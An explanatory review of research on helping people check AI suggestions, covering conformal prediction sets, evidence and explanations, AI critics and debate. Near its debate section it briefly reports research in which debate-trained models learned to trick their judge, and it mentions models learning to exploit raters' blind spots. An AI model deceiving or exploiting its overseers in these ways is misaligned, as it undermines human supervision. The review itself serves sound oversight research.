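A top-10 list makes reviewers read nine unnecessary candidates when the machine's first answer is almost certainly right. *Conformal prediction* instead produces *prediction sets*, lists that are short when the model is confident and long when it is uncertain. The user chooses an error rate, which is how often the list may omit the right answer. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a common version of the method, which works with any model that gives a probability for each possible answer:

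1. Collect items with known answers that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration items.
2. Give each one a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n calibration items and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
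4. For a new item, calculate the same score for every possible answer and list those at or below the threshold.

Suppose the company that sorts customer messages has 99 calibration messages and accepts an error rate of 10%. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

| Label | Probability for "Why did you charge me twice?" | Probability for "My parcel never came and I want my money back" |
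|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Refunds | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Delivery | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Account | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **Set shown** | Billing | Refunds, delivery, billing |

With this threshold, no set can have more than five labels, because the probabilities add up to one. If no label reaches 0.20, the set is empty and the reviewer has to work unaided.

The method achieves its coverage because the new message's right label also has a score. If the new message is of the same kind as the calibration messages, that score is equally likely to fall at any position when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right label. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor model will need longer sets.

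### Where the coverage guarantee can fail

The 90% is an average over all items. If nine tenths of the messages are in English and one tenth in Portuguese, the sets could contain the right label for 94% of the English messages and only 54% of the Portuguese ones, and the average would still be 90%. Reviewers of Portuguese messages would find the right label missing almost half the time. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't mean that a particular set has a 90% chance of containing the right label. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe the guarantee as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty.

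The 90% coverage is also an average over every calibration sample the company might have drawn, so the threshold from any one sample may cover more or less than 90%. With 99 calibration items, the standard deviation of actual coverage is about three percentage points, and four times as many items would halve it.

A company can calculate a separate threshold for each group, but it then needs enough calibration items from each, and these are hard to get for rare groups. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, an adjusted version of the standard method raised simulated reviewers' accuracy on the categories where they did worst and lowered it only slightly on the categories where they did best.

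The guarantee also no longer holds when new items differ from the calibration items, for example because the company starts selling a new product. And it assumes that one of the possible answers is right, which is false in a face search for someone who isn't in the database.

### Fixed and variable lists compared

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better with conformal sets than with top-3 lists on three tasks that require no special training. The first task was to name an object in a photograph taken from an awkward angle and shown for only 0.22 seconds. The second was to choose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment. The third was to decide whether a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to a company, a body of water or some other kind of thing.

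For each task, 50 people worked without a list, 50 with a top-3 list and 50 with a conformal set, for 450 participants in all. After 20 practice items, each person judged 100 photographs or 50 texts. They could choose an answer outside the list, and they saw the right answer after every decision.

The researchers matched the error rate of the conformal sets to that of the top-3 lists, so both had similar coverage, and told participants what that coverage was. They hid the model's probabilities and its ranking of the answers, so position effects can't explain the results.

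| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Coverage of the top-3 lists | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Coverage of the conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of the conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Accuracy gain, top-3 list over no list | 0.3 (p = 0.1) | 0.8 (p < 0.001) | 0.6 (p = 0.003) |
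| Accuracy gain, conformal set over top-3 list | 0.5 (p = 0.01) | 0.4 (p = 0.02) | 0.7 (p < 0.001) |

The gains in the last two rows are in standard deviations. Conformal sets led to higher accuracy than either top-3 lists or no list in all three tasks, while top-3 lists improved on no list in only two. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only improvements, but the advantage of conformal sets over top-3 lists would remain significant in two-sided tests.

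Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster. People with conformal sets were the fastest in two tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only in the names task. In the emotions task, people without a list were the fastest, perhaps because reading a list takes time.

In the emotions and names tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people in any of the three groups. People shown conformal sets identified 59.1% of the emotions, people shown top-3 lists identified 55.4%, and the model identified 67.2%. People outperformed the model only in the objects task, where they did so even without a list.

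Most mistakes about emotions happened when people were shown the right answer but chose another. People got 40.9% of comments wrong, while the conformal sets omitted the right answer for only 8.2%. The right answer was therefore on the list for at least 80% of their errors (32.7% of all comments), so a longer list would hardly have helped.

### What makes conformal sets useful

Cresswell and colleagues attribute the advantage of conformal sets to their shorter average length and to what the length indicates about the model's uncertainty. The trial can't separate these two effects, but people benefited most from sets with only one answer, which work exactly like a single suggestion. No group received a single suggestion for every item, so we don't know whether that would have worked just as well. In the emotions and names tasks, a person who always accepted the model's top answer would have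 scored above every group's average.

Two follow-up experiments with 150 more people fit this explanation. In the emotions task, the researchers used a less refined method that lengthened the average set from 2.49 to 2.77 labels and produced fewer single-answer sets. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In the objects task, they replaced the model with a weaker one that was right only 61.1% of the time. The better model improved accuracy much more for people shown conformal sets than for those shown top-3 lists. It produced more single-answer sets, whereas a top-3 list always leaves two wrong answers to reject.

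People shown conformal sets chose an answer from the set 92% to 99% of the time, close to the coverage they had been told. The match doesn't show that they went outside the set when it lacked the correct answer, because someone who went outside it on a random 8% of items would also match a coverage of 92%.

The lists also passed on some of the model's weaknesses. The model was poor at recognising a few types of object, including batteries, buckets and blankets, and people shown conformal sets tended to do worse on these than people without a list.

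### Long lists and unfamiliar images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) divided 600 people equally among four conditions: no list, a single suggestion, a top-10 list and a conformal set. Each person labelled 16 photographs from 1,000 possible categories and could search for an answer that was not on the list. Overall accuracy was 41% without a list. The three displays raised it by similar amounts, to 63% with a single suggestion, 64% with ten candidates and 66% with a conformal set.

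The average doesn't show the large differences between images. Twelve of the 16 photographs had severe blur, snow or frost added to imitate conditions the model wasn't trained for. The conformal sets grew in response, and for hard images the median set went from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, depending on the distortion. In the table, bracketed figures give the share of images for which the display contained the right answer. "Shorter" and "longer" compare sets within the same kind of image.

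| Images | Single suggestion | Top-10 list | Conformal set | Average labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, shorter sets | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) | 8.0 |
| Distorted, easy | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) | 16.6 |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) | 30.1 |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) | 90.8 |

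On the easy distorted images, every display contained the right answer, and people did best when they saw only that answer, because extra candidates could only distract them. On the hard images, the single suggestion was usually wrong, and conformal sets helped because they still contained the right answer 90% of the time.

In the last row, where the ten candidates usually omitted the right answer, people who saw them labelled 30.1% of images correctly, compared with 52.2% for people without a list. The wrong candidates seem to have kept people from answers they would have found alone. People with conformal sets did about as well as those without a list, so reading some 90 labels didn't help them.

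Each hard group in these comparisons contained only ten images, so a few unusual photographs could change the results. Zhang and colleagues showed the model's probabilities beside the single suggestions and top-10 lists but not beside the conformal sets, so part of the difference on easy images may come from the probabilities rather than the length of the list.

Asking reviewers which list they prefer is unlikely to show how many candidates to display. Participants earned 25 cents for each right answer, and the displays raised their earnings by an average of 86 to 98 cents. Yet when asked what they would pay to use the same display for another 16 images, they offered an average of $1.70 to $1.84, with little difference between the three displays.

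### How to decide from a set

Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. When a model's probabilities are accurate and the reviewer has no information that the model lacks, the best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss. A set without probabilities doesn't show how likely each of its answers is, so the reviewer has to estimate this.

In an invented example, a doctor assesses a photograph of a rash. From experience, she thinks that half of such patients have eczema, a third psoriasis and a sixth ringworm. Steroid cream suits the first two but would give a patient with ringworm ten extra days of illness. A laboratory test would avoid that mistake but delay treatment by four days. A system with 95% coverage shows her a set that contains psoriasis and ringworm. She could reason in at least three ways:

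- She could give the two listed conditions 95% between them and keep her original ratio of two to one. Ringworm then has a probability of 32%, the cream costs 3.2 days on average, and she prescribes it.
- She could treat both as equally likely. The cream now costs five days on average, so she orders the test.
- She could compare the worst outcomes, which are ten days for the cream and four for the test. Again, she orders the test.

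The first approach applies the 95% to this set, although it is only an average over all sets. It also ignores that the model may list ringworm more readily than psoriasis. The doctor could do better if she had records of past patients with the same set. If more than 40% of them had ringworm, the test would be worth the delay. But she would then be relying on the records, and the coverage guarantee would hardly matter.

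Hullman and colleagues cite one case in which theory does give an answer. Kiyani and colleagues (2025) proved that people who know only the set and its coverage, and want to limit their worst-case loss, should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. This is the doctor's third approach. It makes sense when missing an illness would be far worse than ordering an unnecessary test. However, a long set will often include a dangerous but unlikely condition, so a doctor who always followed this rule could order many tests.

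People use sets in different ways. Among Zhang and colleagues' participants who saw conformal sets, about 39% said they looked at the predictions first and then assessed them, and about 23% said they formed their own idea first and then checked whether it was in the set. The best coverage may differ between these two groups, so Hullman and colleagues warn against generalizing about coverage from any single experiment.

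### Restricting reviewers to the set

A system can require reviewers to choose from the candidates shown, so they don't have to decide whether to answer outside that set. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that good results would otherwise depend on people knowing when to do so.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), 2,751 people recruited online sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories such as "dog" or "truck", giving 194,407 answers in total. Some had to choose from a model's set of candidate categories, while others could also click "Other" and pick any category. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could leave it, at every error rate in the range where the sets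 were most useful.

Restricting reviewers to the candidate set reduces h0 to zero, because they can't give the right answer when the set omits it. But it also prevents them from choosing an answer outside a set that contains the right one, which can raise h1. If coverage is 95% and unrestricted reviewers find the right answer for a fifth of the omitted items, restriction loses one right answer per 100 items. It then increases overall accuracy if it raises h1 by a little more than one percentage point.

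Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result by counting the answers of people who were free to choose answers outside the set. These people found the right answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. This comparison is suggestive but incomplete, because some of the wrong answers were in the set, and restricting people to the set would not have prevented those. It would have been more informative to count how often people chose an answer outside the set when the set contained the right answer.

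In the same experiment, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected answers for every set that their method could produce for each photograph. This gives better evidence on length than comparing short and long conformal sets, because long sets usually accompany hard items, and people would do worse on those even if length had no effect. When the set contained the right answer, people were more accurate with smaller sets, except on easy photographs, where they were almost always right.

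They used this pattern to find the best error rate while people worked. With 120 calibration images, there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each separately would take many answers. But someone who picks the right label from a set of five would presumably also pick it from a smaller set that still contained it, and someone who fails with five would presumably also fail with eight. From each answer, they could infer the likely result for at least half of the remaining thresholds, so about seven answers provide one result for all 120. A company could use the same approach to choose a list length that suits its reviewers, as long as it eventually learns the right answers.

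*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) mentions an algorithm that chooses the labels in each set to improve human accuracy and that did better than standard conformal sets.

### The cost of taking away the choice

Restricting people to the candidates shown can make them give wrong answers to items they would have got right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this *counterfactual harm* and shows how to estimate it from answers people gave without help, before anyone uses the system.

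Suppose that unaided reviewers get 760 of 1,000 items right, and that a proposed system would omit the right answer from its candidates for 50 items, 20 of which reviewers get right unaided. Reviewers who had to choose from the candidates would get those 20 wrong. If they still chose every right answer that was shown and that they would have found alone, the harm would be exactly 20 items, or 2% of the total.

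Nobody can verify that assumption, because the same person can't judge an item for the first time both with and without the set. Experiments can check the weaker assumption that such sets don't lower accuracy on average. The sets could then still mislead some people if they helped at least as many others. In the example, the sets contain the right answer for 210 items that unaided reviewers get wrong, so they could help on at most 210 items and therefore mislead on at most 210. The harm could be anywhere from 2% to 23%, which may be too wide a range for a hospital to act on.

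Straitouri and colleagues' method lets the user set a limit on this harm, then searches for thresholds that stay below it. Using answers from two experiments, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. A company that sorts messages may care only about accuracy, but a doctor would have good reason to object if the system prevented them from giving a correct diagnosis. A fingerprint or face search that restricted reviewers' choices would also have to keep "none of these" as an option.

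The participants in all these experiments were ordinary people doing everyday tasks, even though some of the papers call them "experts". Cresswell et al. and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez both suggest that future work consider doctors. Some evidence from medicine is encouraging. Straitouri et al. cite an older study by Jain et al. in which a Google tool that shows a set of possible skin conditions improved physicians' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

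The available sources include no 2025 or 2026 trial with experts that compared lists of different lengths or tested restricting experts to the listed answers. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use conformal sets to choose which people's answers to combine for each image. Their results come from simulations using labels people had already given to everyday photographs, so they can't show how a radiologist would respond to a list of three diagnoses instead of ten.

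## Supporting evidence and explanations

A doctor who sees three candidate diagnoses still has to work out which one is right. To help, many systems show supporting material alongside a candidate, such as a textbook passage or a paragraph of reasons. How much this material helps depends largely on what the reviewer can use it to check.

### What the reviewer can check

| Shown with the candidate | What the reviewer can check | What she still has to trust |
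|---|---|---|
| A passage from a source | Whether the source contains the passage, and whether the passage supports the candidate | That nothing else in this source or in others contradicts it |
| A similar past case | Whether the two cases look alike | That the past answer was right, and that equally similar cases didn't have other answers |
| Highlighted words or parts of an image | Whether those features are there | That they are good evidence for the candidate |
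| Written reasons | Any step she can compare with the item or with what she knows | Every fact she can't look up |
| A critique, which lists problems with the candidate | Each problem, by looking at the place it refers to | That there are no other problems |
| Arguments for rival answers | Facts on which the two sides disagree | That one side has mentioned the fact that matters most |

Highlighted text can look like evidence for a program's answer when it isn't. If a program answers a factual question and highlights a sentence in a reliable encyclopedia, that sentence may be enough to settle it. If it calls a hotel review fake and highlights the words that influenced it most, the reviewer learns how the program reached its verdict, but not whether those words indicate a fake. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment on this task. People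 recognised fake reviews 51.1% of the time alone, hardly better than guessing, and 74.6% of the time with the program's verdicts and highlights. The program alone was right 87.0% of the time. People would have done better to accept every verdict, so the highlights evidently didn't help them tell which ones to reject.

Showing a reviewer a similar past case lets her compare the two herself, but there is little evidence on how much this helps. In one experiment listed by Fok and Weld, people classified images with the most similar known images beside them. People and the program together did better than either alone, but this was also true when people saw only the program's answer and its confidence. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology specialists saw example images only together with the AI's estimate, so the effect of the examples can't be separated from that of the estimate.

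Skin cancer diagnosis would be a good subject for comparing kinds of support, because a doctor can check a suspicious mole against photographs of earlier ones that a laboratory has tested. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes a study of people diagnosing skin lesions that has some of the features this comparison would need. It recruited 41 users of a training website and sorted them by their first scores on the site into low, medium and high experience, so researchers can see who gains from help. A comparison would also need to show the same images to some readers with only a diagnosis and to others with confirmed past cases or highlighted areas. Four of every ten images in the study showed a cancer or an early form of one, so a new trial would also need a more realistic mix.

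### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They give the example of a program that solves a maze. If the program only names an exit, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall, which is much faster than finding a path herself. If the path crosses no walls, the exit is right, but if it does cross one, the exit may still be right because another route could lead there.

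Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that people choose how much to check by weighing the effort against the benefit. They state this argument in words, but a simple calculation shows how it works. Let p be the share of right suggestions, s the time it takes to solve an item afresh, v the time it takes to check a suggestion with the help of the evidence, and L what an error costs the reviewer, expressed in seconds of her work. Assume that solving and checking always reveal the truth. The average cost per item is then

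Accepting unchecked = (1 − p) × L

Solving afresh = s

Checking, then solving if the suggestion is wrong = v + (1 − p) × s

Checking costs less than solving afresh when v is below p × s. It costs less than accepting unchecked when v is below (1 − p) × (L − s). In these invented examples, the machine is right on 80% of items:

| | s | v | L | Accept unchecked | Solve afresh | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
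| Easy item | 10 | 10 | 200 | 40 | 10 | 12 | Solve afresh |
| Hard item, clear evidence | 60 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 60 | 32 | Check |
| Hard item, laborious evidence | 60 | 45 | 200 | 40 | 60 | 57 | Accept unchecked |
| The same, with errors that cost more | 60 | 45 | 400 | 80 | 60 | 57 | Check |

On the easy item, the evidence doesn't help because the reviewer can find the answer just as quickly without it. On the hard item, she uses the evidence if it is clear or if she has a lot to lose. Reviewers also have less reason to check a very accurate machine. If it were right on 99% of items, checking would reduce the second-row reviewer's effort only if it took her less than 1.4 seconds.

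L is the harm a mistake does to the reviewer, which may be much less than the harm it does to her employer or to a patient. A reviewer who is paid by the item and never hears about her mistakes has little reason to open even the clearest evidence.

### Testing the argument with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares along each side. When the AI was wrong, the path it gave always went through a wall. The results mostly followed the pattern in the table:

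- People who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong exits in the medium mazes than in the small ones.
- A path drawn on the maze made no detectable difference in the small and medium mazes. In the largest ones, it reduced the number of wrong exits people accepted and raised their accuracy.
- When the AI gave the path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong exits than with a drawn path. They did no better than people who saw no path at all.
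- People accepted fewer wrong exits when each right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The researchers also expected the drawn path to help in the medium mazes, but it didn't. They suggest that these mazes may not have been hard enough.

In one version for the largest mazes, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group was small, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an answer they can see is wrong. Colouring the path this way has limited practical use, because a program that could do it would already have detected its mistake and wouldn't need to suggest that exit.

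Fok and Weld looked for the same pattern in published research. They listed 29 combinations of study and task and judged whether the explanation let people verify the answer. It did in five, and in all of those the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. The pair outperformed either alone in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well without the explanations.

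Fok and Weld found this split by sorting studies that had already been published, and deciding whether an explanation "enables verification" takes some judgement. At least one result is also disputed. They count a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber among the five successes, while Bansal and colleagues list it among the studies in which the AI would have done better alone. Bansal and colleagues add that the quiz study doesn't report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used.

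### Explanations that make any answer more convincing

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations whose flaws were harder to see. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% on the reviews and 65% on the reasoning questions). About 100 people were in each condition. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the reasoning questions.

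On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

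This agrees with the argument about the effort of checking. People took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlights could save them little work. A law question took about a minute, but the written argument gave people no quick way to check the answer. One of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at the same length. Participants could find the flaw in a bad argument only by working through the question. Language models can also argue fluently for a wrong answer, so these arguments may be a better guide to model-written explanations than the mazes are.

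The book reviews were an exception, because highlights supporting the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and that seeing these obvious errors taught them to rely on it less. Every participant saw the same eight reviews that the AI had got wrong, so a few unusual reviews could also explain the exception.

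On the beer reviews, better explanations made participants more likely to find the AI useful but did not significantly improve their accuracy. When an expert had chosen the highlights, 70% found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only an answer and its confidence.

### Source passages or a written explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared checking claims using a language model's explanations with checking them using source passages. The study had 80 participants, 16 in each of five conditions. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, which other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One group saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, totaling nearly 1,900 words. Another saw only a short explanation by ChatGPT, which was given the same paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims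 correctly.

| | Claim only | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | – | 2.53 | 1.01 |

People shown explanations were as accurate as people shown passages and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Neither group matched ChatGPT's accuracy of 78%.

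Whether reading the passages is more reliable than reading explanations, as Si and colleagues conclude, depends on how often the model is wrong. The break-even formula for suggestions also applies here, with readers of the passages in place of unaided reviewers. Compared with them, readers of explanations were 8 percentage points more accurate when the model was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations therefore lead to higher accuracy if the model is right on more than about 70% of claims (0.19 ÷ 0.27), though this figure is rough because each group had only 16 people. Even with a more accurate model, a newspaper might prefer passages because readers would catch more of the model's errors, even if they made more errors of their own.

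### Helping people who rate AI answers

AI laboratories also employ people to check the facts in a model's answers. The laboratories use these ratings to evaluate and train the model, so the model may learn to repeat errors that raters miss. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of ways to help raters. The raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The team trained an AI to divide a sentence into separate claims, search the web, select quotations, write its reasons and give a rating. The team could then show raters all or part of this output.

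Ten groups, averaging about 72 people, worked with different displays. One group saw no AI output, but all groups could research the sentences online. The main comparison used 280 sentences that the AI was unsure about, of which it rated only 60.5% correctly.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
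| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasons and ratings | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. The quotations were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasons and ratings accepted more of its right answers but many more of its wrong ones. The search results alone made little difference (68.7%).

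Here the display with reasons and ratings would lead to higher accuracy than quotations alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of sentences, close to the 70% from the experiment by Si and colleagues. Consistent with this, some other displays in the study led to higher accuracy than quotations alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. A laboratory should probably hide the AI's verdict if it sends its raters only difficult sentences, but might do better to show it if it sends them every sentence.

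The results don't perfectly fit the argument that the displays help by reducing raters' effort. Every display increased the time raters spent on a sentence, and the search results increased it a lot, with or without the selected quotations, so the quotations can't have helped by saving time. They may have improved accuracy by leading raters to good sources they wouldn't have found on their own, even though reading those sources takes time.

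Bonuses also had a different effect than in the mazes. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus made unaided raters more accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), but raters who saw the AI's reasons and ratings still over-relied on them. Closer scrutiny will reveal a wall in a maze, but it may only make a plausible, mistaken summary more familiar.

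The benefit of the quotations also disappeared with practice. In a later round, when raters had more experience with such tasks, unaided accuracy on the same 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy, and raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, were less accurate (70.0%) than unaided raters. A laboratory would have to repeat its tests as its raters improve, because a display that helped them as beginners may later make them less accurate.

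### Selective and invented evidence

Software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in its source, as the system at Google DeepMind did automatically. This check rules out invented quotations but not misleading ones. For example, a leaflet might say that a medicine is safe for adults and add in the next sentence that people with kidney disease must not take it. If a system quotes only the first sentence, a doctor who checks the quotation will find it in the leaflet, but she would have to read on to discover the warning.

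Search can leave out important evidence by accident. In the Wikipedia experiment, the ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to judge the claim in 81.5% of cases, and some but not all of them in another 11.5%. A claim with two parts can look well supported when the reader sees proof of the first and nothing about the second.

A system can also select evidence that favours its own answer. Jain and colleagues ran their AI 50 times on each sentence and took its most common rating as its verdict. They showed raters the evidence from a run that had reached this verdict, so when the verdict was wrong, the quotations came from a run that had made the same mistake. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations still did no worse on these sentences than unaided raters. They seem to have been able to draw their own conclusions from evidence that had led the AI to the wrong verdict,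 as long as they didn't see that verdict.

Quotations can make a bad explanation more persuasive. Participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues often said that ChatGPT's explanation convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. They were not shown the passages themselves. A link to the source would have let them check, although the argument about the effort of checking suggests that few would do so if they rarely expected to find a mistake.

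In the fifth condition, participants saw both the explanation and the passages, with citations linking the two. They followed fewer wrong explanations but were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the passages.

### Critiques of code

Besides arguing for its own answer, a machine can look for faults in a proposed answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained language models to do this for computer code. The critic receives a question and a proposed answer, quotes parts of the answer and attaches a comment to each problem it finds. A reviewer can look at the quoted line and, if the comment names an input that will make the program fail, run the program with that input. Confirming a bug may take a minute even when finding it may take hours, much as a path drawn through a maze is easier to check than to find.

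To test the critics, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew which bugs there were to find. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, recording separately whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. A single score would not have distinguished a critique that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim from one that makes no mistakes but raises only trivial complaints.

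According to Jain and colleagues' summary, the critic did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. They also mention a trade-off in the results between how comprehensive a critique is and how much of it is made up.

How thorough a critic should be depends on how much harm false reports do. In an invented example, 20 of 100 programs contain a serious bug. A cautious critic makes 10 reports, nine of them right, while a thorough one makes 40, 16 of them right. If a programmer needs three minutes to check each report, the thorough critic's reports take her an extra hour and a half and reveal seven more bugs, or about 13 minutes per extra bug. That is worth the time for hospital software, if she can tell real bugs from false reports. If she can't, she may change code that already worked, and after 24 false reports she may also stop reading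 them carefully.

### Arguments on both sides

A critique gives the case against an answer. A system can also give the case for each of two rival answers and let the reviewer choose between them. Each case is meant to expose the other's mistakes and omissions.

Si and colleagues had ChatGPT explain both why a claim was true and why it was false. One claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. The supporting explanation named the spacecraft, Voyager 2, and said Neptune had 14 moons. The opposing explanation argued that more than one spacecraft must have visited because people had proposed further missions, and that 14 moons contradicted "more than 13". A careful reader could tell that the opposing explanation was wrong. People who saw both explanations followed the model's errors less often than people who saw only one, but again they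 were no more accurate overall than people who read the passages.

Bansal and colleagues found a similar result when they explained the AI's two most likely answers. When the AI was unsure, participants who had seen both explanations agreed with it less often, but overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Doubting the AI's answer improves accuracy only if the person can then find the right one.

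The raters at Google DeepMind did slightly worse with opposing arguments than without any help (64.9% versus 67.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arguments neither helped them when the AI was right nor misled them when it was wrong, so the raters may have ignored them. The display with opposing arguments had twice as much text as the next longest one, and the researchers hadn't trained their model to argue for both ratings.

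In a full *debate*, two AI systems also answer each other over several rounds before a judge decides. Researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results since then. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debaters in that setup can give the judge new information and quote the text against each other.

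Carro and colleagues tested debate without such a hidden text. Their topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. People first chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate and chose again. In the debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each over three turns of up to 100 words. A comparison group heard from a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

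Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the group with a single adviser. This is better evidence for debate than the earlier experiments with short arguments gave, but the debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so more than half of its gain only brought it up to that level. The groups were also small, with about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, judging by the percentages. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in their final accuracy therefore runs from about 6 percentage points in favour of the adviser to 24 in favour of debate.

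The single adviser was also wrong about half the time, more often than most real systems, because the researchers assigned it the true statement and the false one in separate sessions. Under those conditions, an adviser that is equally persuasive either way will mislead as many people as it helps. The experiment is therefore a better guide to supervising an AI that may be trying to deceive than to reviewing suggestions from a machine that is usually right.

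To test whether judging a debate taught people something more general, another group judged one and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Language models that judged the debates showed no comparable gain in most settings, so a laboratory can't assume that a cheaper model would judge as well as a person.

If laboratories train models to win debates, the models may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 research by Wells and colleagues in which such training, with a language model as the judge, raised accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to trick the judge. Human judges have weaknesses too, and rewarding debaters for winning gives them an incentive to exploit those weaknesses.

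## Uncertain and conflicting cases

Checking a machine's answers takes time, so many organisations have people check only the items for which the machine's confidence is low. On these items, the machine is also most often wrong, and reviewers are most likely to disagree with it and with each other.

### Referral and the machine's accuracy

Under *referral*, the machine decides the items on which its confidence is above some threshold and sends the rest to people. It can instead refer items with large prediction sets. Either way, the machine is less accurate on the items people see than it is overall.

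In a hypothetical example, a machine answers 1,000 items and gets 92% right. It handles 800 of them without review, getting 792 right (99%), and refers the other 200 to a person. It gets 128 of those 200 right (64%). The referral threshold works well, because 72 of the machine's 80 errors reach a person.

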